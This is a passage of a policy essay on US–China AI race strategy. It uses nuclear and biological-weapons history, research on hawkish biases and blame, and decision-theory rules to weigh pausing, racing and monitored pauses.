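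York then asks how bad it would have been for the United States to hold back while Stalin cheated. He compares what happened with two alternatives in which the United States starts a crash programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953, which used some fusion fuel but wasn't a true hydrogen bomb.

| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
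| Restraint, most probable result | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Restraint, worst plausible result | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the United States would have finished a few months before or after the Soviet Union. York thinks this gap would hardly have mattered, since it takes years to turn a first test into a large arsenal and the United States had more factories. The United States would also have had its atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton bomb it tested in 1952. He concludes that the widespread fear of disaster was "almost surely wrong".

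York's more probable case is less secure. He expected a long Soviet delay partly because Soviet scientists would not have had fallout from the American test of 1952 to analyse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) still maintains that American tests gave other countries essential information. But Holloway, drawing on a Russian weapons scientist's study of Soviet archives, reports that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from that test and found the crucial idea themselves in early 1954. If so, American restraint would have slowed them only by making their work less urgent. The truth may therefore lie nearer York's worst case, which he still thought tolerable.

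York put the odds that restraint would have worked at "much less than an even chance", but he thought the prize was worth a small risk. He hoped that a few years' delay might have left the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin. In the terms of the earlier examples, if misplaced trust loses 1 unit and needless racing loses 9, restraint is the better choice when trust in the rival exceeds 10%.

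The United States avoided misplaced trust and, if Sakharov was right, needless racing too, though both it and the Soviet Union ended up with far more destructive weapons. It couldn't have known this at the time because, according to Holloway, it had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before August 1953.

Two features of this case don't carry over easily to AI. First, American atomic bombs would still have deterred an attack by a Soviet Union with hydrogen bombs, so cheating could not have brought a decisive victory. The same might be true of AI if Fearon is right that nuclear forces could survive a superintelligence, but Aschenbrenner expects the opposite. Second, a hydrogen bomb has to be exploded in a test before anyone can rely on it, and the United States had a system for detecting distant tests ready just in time for the first Soviet one. A training run produces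 no fallout for such a system to detect.

### The biological weapons ban

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before there was any treaty, and the United States then destroyed its stockpiles. Britain proposed a ban, which the Soviet Union at first opposed and then accepted in 1971. The final text, which Moscow and Washington negotiated, left out the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for inspections.

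In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told Congress that the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed in April 1972. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, and at least seven or eight plants that could together have made thousands of tons of disease agents within a year of receiving an order. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that much of this work took place under the cover of civilian institutes and a supposedly ordinary drugs company, Biopreparat.

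This is the clearest case of misplaced trust among the four, and the strongest evidence against assuming that a rival which signs an agreement must be willing to keep it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The Defense Intelligence Agency publicly accused Moscow of violating the treaty in its booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*. But Western governments lacked inside evidence of the programme's scale until the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989, 17 and a half years after the treaty was signed. If that were a typical delay, the chance of getting proof in any month would be about 0.5%, a tenth of the figure in the earlier detection example, though an AI agreement with inspectors ought to produce proof sooner.

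The cheating continued after it was proven. According to Leitenberg, senior American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the same officers in charge. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

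The Soviet cheating harmed the United States less than might be expected. Soviet delivery systems couldn't reach any American state except Alaska, nobody used the weapons in a war, and American nuclear forces continued to deter a large attack. The likely targets were Europe, NATO's bases there and China, so allies carried more of the risk than the United States, which had negotiated the treaty. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could likewise leave Japan or Taiwan with more of the risk from cheating.

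A spiral theorist would notice that after the United States really had given up its biological weapons, part of its government was persuading the Soviets that it hadn't. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about American weapons research to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent went on telling Moscow that the Americans still had a secret biological weapons programme, and nobody informed the National Security Council until early 1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception hadn't caused the decision to break the treaty. But it may still have led the Soviets to expand their anthrax programme, according to the history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, as reported in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

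The Soviet Union also didn't break every agreement. Six weeks after signing the biological weapons treaty that it went on to break, it signed the first SALT agreements, which limited missiles and missile defences. It mostly kept to those, although it later violated one by building a radar in Siberia. American satellites could count missile silos and eventually found the radar, but nothing visible from space distinguished a weapons laboratory from a vaccine factory. The same leaders complied more where others could check, which is a reason to worry less about whether China is willing to keep its promises in general and more about which promises the United States could check.

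### How leaders choose their analogies

Jeffrey Record, an American defence scholar, thinks that no historical event has influenced American decisions to use force since 1945 more than the appeasement of Hitler. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, studied the American choices in Vietnam in 1965 and found that officials used analogies to work out what kind of problem they faced, what was at stake and which policies might succeed, not just to justify decisions they had already made.

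Khong thinks the Korean War shaped President Johnson's Vietnam policy more than Munich did. Korea suggested that the United States could stop a communist invasion, but also that China might enter the war if American forces went too far, so Johnson ruled out the harshest attacks on North Vietnam. Under Secretary of State George Ball compared the situation to the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu, but his colleagues argued that the comparison didn't hold. Khong's interviews and documents suggest that analogies mattered most when officials were rejecting options.

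Ernest May had reached a similar conclusion in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973). He found that policymakers usually took the first analogy that came to mind, didn't look for others, and didn't ask where it failed to fit. Leaders can therefore choose a precedent that suits them without being cynical, because the first one they think of will tend to match what they already believe. *Another Munich crisis?*, published in an Australian think tank's *The Strategist*, adds that reasoning from one case to another has the same weakness whether the decision is where to eat or whether to invade Iraq.

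Some analogies in the AI debate close off options. Amodei compared selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. People who accept that comparison have no reason to examine whether Washington could trade some chips for inspections, just as those who accept that AI is a "suicide race" have no reason to ask whether a careful developer could finish safely. Both comparisons might be right, but they need supporting arguments.

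May and his colleague Richard Neustadt later suggested a simple remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986), which was to list how a past case resembles the present one and how it differs before drawing a lesson from it. One difference between the hydrogen bomb and AI is that governments controlled the whole bomb project, while private companies own most of today's AI. Another is that the advisers of 1949 had no reason to fear that a finished bomb would pursue its own aims.

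## Hawkish biases and who is blamed for which mistake

Leaders who seize on the first analogy that fits their beliefs may misjudge a rival in other ways too. Their choices depend partly on how people judge an adversary and on which mistake would ruin their reputation, even though a government could in principle decide by estimating the harm from misplaced trust and from needless racing.

American officials mostly treat misplaced trust as the worse mistake. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson quote several of them, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and Vice President Vance, who worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Hegseth and Vance may be right, but Arbel and Tokson complain that talk of a race makes this ranking seem too obvious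 to need the cost-benefit analysis that other technologies get.

### Why hawks win arguments

In *Why Hawks Win* (Foreign Policy, 2007), Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon listed errors of judgment that psychologists had documented over 40 years. They found that all of these errors favoured hawks, meaning advisers who prefer coercion and doubt the value of concessions. A leader who hears from a hawk and a dove will therefore tend to find the hawk too persuasive. Their longer chapter, *Hawkish Biases* (2009), describes the experiments.

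Many of the experiments concern overconfidence. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they taught better than their institution's average. In a war game, players who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to have overrated themselves beforehand, though this effect was statistically significant only for men. Wars often begin when the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning add up to more than 100%, and an AI race could begin the same way. An overconfident government might also overestimate its engineers' ability to control what they built.

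People also read too much into a rival's behaviour. In one experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. Even when the experimenters said they had told the writers which side to take, participants treated the essays as evidence of the writers' own opinions. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and give too little weight to their circumstances.

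People tend to put a disliked rival's bad behaviour down to its character and its good behaviour down to pressure. Daniel Heradstveit found this pattern when he interviewed political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria. This bias can make even good evidence nearly useless. In an earlier example, a government raised its estimate that a rival was willing from 50% to 86% after the rival admitted inspectors to its data centres, because a defector would admit them only one time in ten. Someone who thinks outside pressure would make a defector admit them five times in ten should raise the estimate to only 55%.

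Leaders assume that their own good intentions are obvious, as Jervis noted in his spiral model. In 1950 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, was convinced that China knew the forces advancing towards its border in Korea meant it no harm, but China sent in almost 800,000 troops.

Loss aversion makes concessions harder. Most people refuse a bet with even odds of losing $100 or winning $200. When experimenters gave mugs to half of a class, those students valued the mugs at $7.12 and the others at $3.50. Negotiators count what they give up as a loss and what they receive as a gain, so if two countries each cut their arsenals by 10%, both may feel they got the worse of the deal. In an AI agreement, Washington would mind losing its lead, and Beijing its secrecy, more than either would value the other's restraint.

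People also gamble to avoid a sure loss. Most would rather take a 90% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $890 for certain, although the gamble loses $900 on average. A country falling behind in AI faces a similar choice, and it might cut corners on safety or attack its rival's data centres rather than accept second place.

Kahneman and Renshon also describe a "pseudo-certainty" effect, in which people treat something as certain when it depends on an earlier event that may not happen. In one experiment, participants had a 25% chance of reaching a choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, and 74% chose the sure $30. The experimenters then offered the same odds in a single step, as a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and 58% preferred the larger prize. Israeli hawks made a similar mistake when they opposed returning the Sinai to Egypt. The territory would certainly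 have helped in another war, but they gave too little weight to the chance that returning it would prevent one.

The warning that China would win if it cheated has the same appeal, because it leaves out how likely China is to cheat and how much inspections would reduce that chance. The effect can also help doves, because the warning that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone leaves out how likely a country is to lose control of one.

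People also value an offer less because a rival made it, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation. Israeli Jews rated a peace plan written by the Israeli government lower when experimenters attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to the government. This bias may partly explain why Beijing tends to treat American proposals on AI as traps, though Beijing also had real reasons for suspicion.

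### When suspicion is correct

Kahneman and Renshon accept that hawks are sometimes right, as they were about Hitler. They also think it reasonable to demand much better than even odds before trusting a dangerous adversary. A break-even trust above 50% already includes that caution, so bias is an additional error. Suppose the break-even trust is 67% and an impartial observer would put the chance that China is willing at 75%. A government whose bias lowers its own estimate to 60% will race, even though its threshold is sensible.

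Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007) summarises two replies. Matthew Continetti, of the conservative Weekly Standard, argued that doves make the attribution error just as often, because they take a rival's docility at face value just as hawks take its hostility at face value. Matthew Yglesias, of the liberal American Prospect, supported the original argument, reasoning that most decisions to go to war have been mistakes for at least one side, though he couldn't count the wars that firmness prevented.

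Continetti's objection is the more serious, and Kahneman and Renshon don't fully answer it. They relied on experiments that mostly had nothing to do with conflict. They say they can't prove a bias caused any particular decision and have found no deep reason why the biases should favour hawks. The biases may also vary between countries. One study they cite found that Japanese participants were much less prone to unrealistic optimism than Canadians. Abbe's (2026) review of research on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other describes both similarities and differences.

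Governments usually decide in groups. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments testing whether groups correct individuals' errors. Co-author Carly Wayne later said that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction (Harvard Gazette, *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022). In a separate experiment by Wayne, Kertzer and others, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less.

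A lead in AI may not calm a government's fears. *The Damocles Delusion* reports that people who feel powerful see more threats. In experiments, rising power made Americans feel more threatened than declining power did. In American government documents from the Cold War, signs that officials felt powerful went together with greater fear of the Soviet Union and China. If a lead in AI has the same effect, that weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that a two-year lead would make the United States confident enough to slow down.

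### Who gets blamed

Leaders who race a rival that would have agreed usually escape the public blame that leaders face for trusting a cheater, because nobody can see an agreement that never happened.

Mattes and Weeks (2019) measured part of this asymmetry in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. In 2017 they asked 1,200 American adults to read about an imaginary president in 2027 who faced a dispute with China in the Arctic. Some people read that he was a hawk, others that he was a dove. In half of the stories he withdrew troops and cancelled exercises, and in the other half he changed nothing.

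In *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (Good Authority, 2020), Mattes and Weeks report that conciliation raised disapproval of the dove by 35.4 percentage points but of the hawk by only 12. They then told respondents how China had reacted. If China had taken advantage, respondents punished both presidents, and the dove more. If China had cooperated, the hawk gained approval while the dove still lost it. A dove who cared only about approval therefore had no reason to try conciliation, even if he was sure China would cooperate. When a president left the troops in place, respondents saw no missed chance for peace to blame him for.

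Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk proposed it, and they saw a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. That suggests Trump could sell an AI agreement to Americans more easily than a president with a gentler reputation. Mattes and Weeks (2018) made the same argument about his talks with North Korea, but the political scientists Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz doubted that he had a hawk's advantage. Hawks may also lack this advantage with foreign audiences. In a 2019 follow-up with 1,455 respondents, Americans were more likely to disapprove of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they expected his country to break its word. Chinese citizens might judge an offer from Trump the same way.

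The public's reaction also depends on what the rival says and on whether the terms look fair. Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, found in a survey experiment that aggressive rhetoric by a foreign leader raised the approval a president could expect from going to war and made compromise less rewarding. In some conflicts, respondents preferred an equal division of what was in dispute and would risk war rather than accept less. An AI agreement that left one country permanently behind would probably struggle to win public support in that country.

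Americans aren't especially warlike, though. In a YouGov poll, 45% said the country should use military force rarely, while only 14% said frequently. A president could share the more common view and still fear looking weak.

The table uses invented probabilities to illustrate how blame can affect a leader's decision. Suppose, as before, that misplaced trust does the country 20 units of harm and needless racing does 10, and that a leader cares about each mistake only to the extent that the public is likely to notice it and blame him.

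| Chance of blame for misplaced trust | Chance of blame for needless racing | Leader's break-even trust |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 67% |
| 80% | 10% | 94% |
| 30% | 10% | 86% |
| 80% | 40% | 80% |

The third row allows for cheating that is discovered only after the leader has left office. Nixon had been out of the White House for 15 years when a defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Even with such a delay, needless racing is the safer mistake for the leader's reputation.

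### Lobbying with the China threat

Companies can make restraint look worse by arguing that it helps China. *When the chips are down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, which one of them summarised for Transformer, describes how technology companies have used the idea of an AI race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. OpenAI's comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

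Well-funded groups have promoted the argument. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded policy group, ran advertisements about the race on Facebook and television. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the lobbying may not have caused the increase, since officials had their own reasons to want it.

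None of this proves the threat is false, but companies cite it to support opposite policies. Anthropic says competition with China calls for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The Transformer article also covers influence from its own side, listing its publisher's main funder, Coefficient Giving, among the organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on chip controls.

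Talk of a race also affects who gets blamed. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI rules at an event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Something similar may happen in China. A participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said that the American plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules to make their case.

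Officials have incentives like these too. Kertzer (2022) and his co-authors collected 2,881 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and argue that advisers' attitudes to force influence what the state does even though the president decides. An adviser who says China can be trusted and turns out to be wrong has made a traceable error, while one who warns of cheating that never happens can claim that the warning deterred it.

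### Blame for losing control

Public blame could also make leaders more cautious. If they lost control of an AI system, the people responsible would be as visible as those who violate a treaty, and the July break-in at Hugging Face made such a failure easier to imagine. So far most of the blame has fallen on companies, as when California sued OpenAI in November. Trump called the danger a hoax in September and was speaking of joint guardrails with Xi two months later, but his reasons for the change are unclear. If voters began to blame presidents for racing, a leader's incentives would move from the second row of the table towards the fourth.

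But the race gives officials and companies a defence. Arbel and Tokson warn that the race can be a "convenient alibi" for labs that neglect safety, because they can say China left them no choice. Fear of blame can also lead to poor decisions. The homeland security secretary suggested that superintelligence might be behind November's computer failures, but the causes turned out to be ordinary. A government equally quick to blame AI might sign an agreement with weak inspections just to show it was doing something.

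### Biases towards trust

Some biases make misplaced trust more likely. Kahneman and Renshon report that people tend to predict what they would like to happen, and concede that leaders can be too optimistic about negotiating a peaceful settlement. The attribution error also reverses when people like someone, so that they put good behaviour down to character and bad behaviour down to circumstances. A president who thinks his counterpart has been fair to him may therefore find excuses for a missing shipment of chips.

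Signing an agreement probably strengthens this tendency. People often persist with a failing project because they have already invested in it, especially in groups and when the person who made the original decision is still in charge. Kahneman and Renshon use this to explain why governments continue losing wars, and it could also explain why a government clings to a treaty that the other side is breaking. Biases may push leaders towards needless racing before an agreement and towards misplaced trust after it. In the earlier breakout example, every two months that Washington spent explaining away the evidence would give China another month of progress.

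### Correcting for bias

Warning people about their biases helps only sometimes. Students who had learned about the attribution error still made it. People who spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives in a computer game became more suspicious of them and more confident in their own mistaken judgments. Training has worked better against overconfidence. In a negotiation experiment described in Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, people who learned about overconfidence showed less of it and did better.

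The usual advice for escaping a spiral is to see the dispute from the rival's side. In 2024 Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek published parallel survey experiments on this in China and the United States. The public in both countries reasoned much as the security dilemma predicts, but taking the other side's perspective didn't reliably help. Its effect depended on people's existing beliefs, and it could backfire when they saw the other country as a threat. This makes sense, because someone who expects hostility will imagine that the rival's plans are hostile. Abbe also warns of risks in using empathy and perspective-taking as remedies.

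Procedures such as outside review may work better than good intentions. Kahneman and Renshon define an unbiased judgment as that of a knowledgeable observer who isn't involved, so a government could ask people with no stake in the race to review its evidence on China, and others to review what AI companies say about their own systems. But the choice of reviewers matters. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside hawks, known as Team B, reassess its intelligence on the Soviet Union, and the panel exaggerated several Soviet weapons programmes.

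Governments can also write down in advance what would change their minds. If officials agree that admitting inspectors would be strong evidence of a willing China, they can't easily dismiss it later as a forced concession. They should also list bad signs, such as China gathering its scattered chips into a few very large clusters. ChinaTalk did something similar in 2025 by naming the signs that would count against its sceptical view. In a signed agreement, a snap-back clause serves the same purpose, because officials choose the trigger before they have a treaty to defend.

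A government can assign a red team to find the flaws in its own plan. For an agreement, the team could look for ways to cheat the inspectors. For a plan to race, it could work out how Beijing would read each step, though its members will have the same biases as everyone else. A team known for always arguing one side will soon be easy to ignore. It would be better to have the same people test every plan twice, first against a rival that would defect and then against one that is willing to cooperate but afraid.

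## Choosing a strategy without knowing the rival's intentions

The plan that does best against a rival who will defect often does worst against one who is willing to cooperate but frightened. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing a plan without knowing which kind of rival one faces. Two governments that agree on every fact about AI and about each other can still choose opposite policies because they follow different rules.

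### Three rules on one table

The payoffs below come from the model by Roussel and colleagues, with neither country ahead and the cost of catastrophe, *C*, set at 3. The regret of each choice is in brackets. For now, the table assumes that a China willing to pause keeps pausing even if the United States races.

| American choice | China is willing | China is a defector | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
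|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 (regret 0) | −0.19 (regret 0.16) | −0.19 | 0.16 |
| Race | 0.33 (regret 0.17) | −0.03 (regret 0) | −0.03 | 0.17 |

Under the expected value rule, a government multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. If it thinks China is equally likely to be willing or a defector, pausing is worth about 0.16 and racing about 0.15, so it should pause. If it thinks the chance that China is willing is below 48%, the break-even trust, it should race.

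A government with no idea of that probability might use maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst result of pausing is −0.19 and the worst result of racing is −0.03, so maximin favors racing. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald thought a rule of this kind was generally reasonable when nobody knew the probabilities. Leonard Savage objected a year later that the rule was "indeed ultra-pessimistic". The economist Manski quotes both in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*.

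Savage's alternative was minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. That option is pausing, with a largest regret of 0.16, compared with 0.17 for racing.

### What each rule takes for granted

In this table, maximin leads to the same choice as being certain that China is a defector, because both options do worst against a defector. The payoffs against a willing China never affect the decision. A government following the rule would race until *C* passed about 8.9, where pausing becomes better even against a defector. At a *C* of 6, racing does only 0.08 better than pausing against a defector and 0.54 worse against a willing China. The government would still race even if it thought China was 95% likely to be willing.

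Mathematicians have tried to justify maximin by deriving it from a few basic principles of choice, but Puppe and Schlag (2006) showed that this derivation needs the payoffs in different situations to overlap. If every payoff in one situation is lower than every payoff in the others, a person could ignore that situation and still obey the principles. The payoffs in the table do not overlap, because even the better result against a defector is far below the worse result against a willing China.

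Minimax regret also relies on an implicit probability, because with two options and two kinds of rival it always gives the same answer as expected value with a 50% chance of each kind. It therefore favours pausing here, where the break-even trust is 48%, just under 50%. The two regrets are equal at a *C* of about 2.9, so a government using this rule would race below that and pause above it. Between 2.9 and 8.9, it would pause while a government using maximin would race.

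By 1954 Savage himself had moved towards probabilities, setting out axioms under which a rational person maximises expected value using their own subjective probabilities. Critics reply that people often have no such probabilities, or none they could defend to colleagues. But a government seldom needs an exact figure. If every serious estimate of China's willingness lies between 60% and 80%, the government should pause at a *C* of 3 whichever estimate is right.

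### Adding a hedge

So far the United States has had to choose between racing and pausing without being able to check on China. Suppose instead that it pauses but also pays for inspectors, spies and a plan for restarting, at a total cost of 0.03, and has a 70% chance of catching a defector soon enough to race on equal terms.

This monitored pause yields 0.47 if China is willing. If China is a defector, the pause yields −0.03 seven times in ten and −0.19 otherwise, which averages about −0.10 after subtracting the cost. The regrets are 0.03 against a willing China and 0.08 against a defector, so the largest regret is about half that of racing or an ordinary pause.

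The advantage depends on how quickly a cheater could gain a lead that matters. The table uses an earlier example's assumption that spies and inspectors have a 5% chance of noticing a hidden project each month.

| Chance of catching a cheater in time | Months the cheater would need | Largest regret of a monitored pause |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 23 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 14 | 0.11 |
| 19% | 4 | 0.16 |
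| 10% | 2 | 0.17 |

If monitoring has a 19% chance of catching a cheater, it saves only as much as it costs. Below 19%, an ordinary pause has the lower maximum regret. If the monthly chance of detection were 0.5%, roughly the rate that the Soviet biological weapons case implies, even a cheater that needed two years would have only an 11% chance of being caught, which is too low for monitoring to be worth its cost to Washington.

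With a 70% chance of detection, a government using expected value should race if it thinks China is less than 35% likely to be willing to pause, choose the monitored pause between 35% and 73%, and pause without monitoring above 73%. The monitored pause is therefore most useful to a government that is unsure, as most governments in this position are. A government using maximin would reject it even if detection never failed, because if China defected, monitoring would leave the government 0.03 worse off than racing from the start.

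Monitors can also wrongly accuse China of cheating when it is willing to pause. If a false alarm sets both countries racing, the United States gets −0.03 instead of 0.50. When China is willing, false alarms do more harm than missed cheating once they occur more than about 9% of the time, and above about 25% the monitored pause is worse than an ordinary one.

A government could also hedge by reducing what it would lose by coming second, as Frelinger and Mueller propose with AGI Rideout. If better defences let the loser of a safe race keep 30% of the value of winning, the largest regret of an ordinary pause would fall to 0.08, the same as for the monitored pause, before counting the cost of the defences.

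### An extra option can reverse the answer

According to Manski, the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out a defect in minimax regret in 1954. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change how the rule ranks the others.

An official choosing between an ordinary pause and racing might propose a third option, racing while sabotaging Chinese data centres. With invented payoffs, this option yields 0.03 if China would defect from a pause, slightly more than plain racing, but only 0.10 if China is willing to pause.

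| American choice | China is willing | China is a defector | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.22 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| Race and sabotage | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The government rejects sabotage because it has by far the largest regret. But having sabotage as an option raises the best available result against a defector from −0.03 to 0.03, which increases the regret of pausing from 0.16 to 0.22. The largest regret of racing is still 0.17, so the government should now race instead of pausing, even though the results of racing and pausing have not changed.

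A defender of the rule could reply that the possibility of sabotage matters, because a government that pauses is then passing up a better option against a defector. That explains why pausing looks worse than before, but not why an option the government has already rejected should make racing better than pausing. Expected value and maximin don't have this problem, because adding an option doesn't change how they rank the others.

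The defect matters in practice because somebody has to draw up the list of options. An official who wanted to race could add an aggressive plan to influence the choice, without expecting anyone to adopt it. The monitored pause would still be chosen after that addition, with a largest regret of 0.13, but it might not be with a different list.

The rule can also favour a compromise that is never the best bet. If monitors would catch only 25% of cheaters in time, the monitored pause has a largest regret of 0.15, slightly lower than the ordinary pause's. Yet at every estimate of China's willingness, either racing or the ordinary pause has a higher expected value. The monitored pause has the highest expected value at some estimates only if monitors catch more than about 36% of cheaters in time.

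### What happens to new evidence

Savage objected to maximin mainly because in some cases no amount of evidence would change the decision. Manski gives the example of a health planner who knows how well an old treatment works and has trial results for a new one. A planner using maximin keeps the old treatment however good the results are, because the new one might still be worse. A planner using minimax regret more or less adopts whichever treatment has done better.

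Inspections of data centres could serve as the trial. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a willing China would admit inspectors six times in ten and a defector one time in ten. The United States could decide in advance to pause if China admits them and race if it refuses. Under this plan, it would race needlessly against a willing China four times in ten, a regret of 0.07, and wrongly trust a defector one time in ten, a regret of 0.02. The plan's largest regret is therefore 0.07, compared with 0.16 for always pausing. A government using maximin would still race whatever China did, because the worst payoff is −0.03 from racing and −0.04 from the plan.

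For minimax regret to work this way, the government has to compare whole plans before the evidence arrives. If it waits until the inspectors are in and then returns to the original table, both kinds of China are still possible and the answer does not change. According to *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler 2015), the statistician Giovanni Parmigiani suggested that minimax regret shares the flaw Savage found in maximin. Expected value avoids this flaw automatically, since the evidence changes the probability.

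The inspection plan also assumes that a willing China wouldn't react when the United States started racing. If a willing China raced in response, the plan's regret against it would rise from 0.07 to 0.21, and an unconditional pause would be better.

### When the choice changes the rival

All three rules work best when the unknown fact doesn't depend on the choice being made, but China's conduct does depend on what the United States does. One way to handle this is to ask how China would respond to each American choice, instead of what it will do. Its responses could follow any of four patterns.

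| How China would respond | Regret of pausing | Regret of racing |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses whatever the United States does | 0 | 0.17 |
| It does whatever the United States does | 0 | 0.53 |
| It races whatever the United States does | 0.16 | 0 |
| It cheats a country that pauses but gives way to one that races | 0.51 | 0 |

The original table compared the first and third patterns. But a willing rival will race if it expects to be cheated, so the second pattern describes it better. If the question is whether China would match the United States or always race, the largest regret is 0.16 for pausing and 0.53 for racing, so minimax regret favours pausing.

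The fourth pattern makes the two choices nearly equal again, at 0.51 and 0.53. A government would respond this way if it had the preferences of the game of chicken, which can't arise in the Roussel model when neither country is ahead. But many people expect a rival to behave in roughly this way. Aschenbrenner, and Amodei in 2024, both expected a rival that saw it was losing to accept the winner's terms. Someone who thinks this likely has a much better argument for racing than someone who thinks China would always race, because in the fourth pattern racing both avoids a loss and makes China stop.

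Past evidence can't fully settle which pattern is right, because China has never faced a serious American offer to pause or a clear American victory. How Washington presents its choice also matters. A pause with a public deadline and a restart plan might lead a government of the fourth kind to keep its word, because cheating would no longer bring an easy win.

### Many futures instead of two

Every answer so far also depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Minimax regret favours pausing at a *C* of 3 but racing at 2.8, and no survey or intelligence report could measure *C* precisely enough to distinguish the two. Even at a *C* of 3, minimax regret would favour racing if a hurried winner had a 14% chance of losing control instead of 15%, with the speed gained by racing unchanged. If luck mattered more in the contest (σ of 0.2 instead of 0.1), minimax regret would favour pausing above a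 *C* of 1.2, and maximin above 2.2. At a *C* of 3, all three rules would then favour pausing, which would be the better choice even if China were certain to race.

Three RAND researchers, Lempert, Popper and Bankes, developed a method for such problems, which they called robust decision making. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), they address situations of "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely different futures are, or how to value the results. They look for a strategy with small regret across a wide range of futures and values, rather than the best strategy for the most likely future.

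They tried the method on a dispute about whether economic growth over the twenty-first century would damage the environment so badly that it undermined itself. The work went in steps:

1. They listed the uncertainties, the available policies and several measures of success, some of which gave weight to poor countries or the environment and some of which didn't.
2. They adapted a simple computer model with 43 adjustable inputs. It couldn't predict the century, but it could generate a great variety of possible ones.
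3. They tested 16 fixed policies, each of which sped up the fall in pollution per unit of output by a set amount. Every one failed badly in some futures. A mild effort did too little where growth was fast and technology slow, and a crash programme wasted money where the problem would largely have solved itself.
4. They added policies that adjusted every year to meet a pollution target. Then they had the computer search for the future in which the best-looking target did worst. It failed when cutting pollution in poor countries cost about ten times what experience suggested, because the effort to meet the target destroyed those countries' economies.
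5. They added a "safety valve", which relaxed the target if it cost more than 1% of GDP. This did well almost everywhere, and the next search turned up a few stranger futures in which it still failed.
6. They didn't try to guess how likely those remaining futures were. They asked how likely a person would have to think them before another policy became the better bet.

The mild effort did very well in three scenarios that environmental researchers had written, including one in which civilisation broke down, but it failed catastrophically in a future only slightly different from the breakdown scenario. The debate over AI strategy mostly considers two kinds of rival, the textbook defector and the willing partner. A strategy that does well against both could likewise fail against a divided government, or one that changes its mind halfway through an agreement.

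The same method applies to the monitored pause. The figures below use the Roussel payoffs with *C* = 3 and invented monitoring rates. They assume that China is either a defector or willing to pause but ready to race in reply. An ordinary pause has a largest regret of 0.16 throughout.

| Version of the plan | A future that tests it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Pause with monitoring | Three false alarms in ten against a willing China | 0.19 |
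| Add a second check before restarting, which cuts false alarms to one in ten but catches only 50% of cheaters in time | The same future | 0.11 |
| The same version | Breakout so fast that the checks catch only 10% of cheaters in time | 0.17 |
| Add slow legal development, which halves the harm an uncaught cheater does but costs another 0.02 | The same future | 0.12 |

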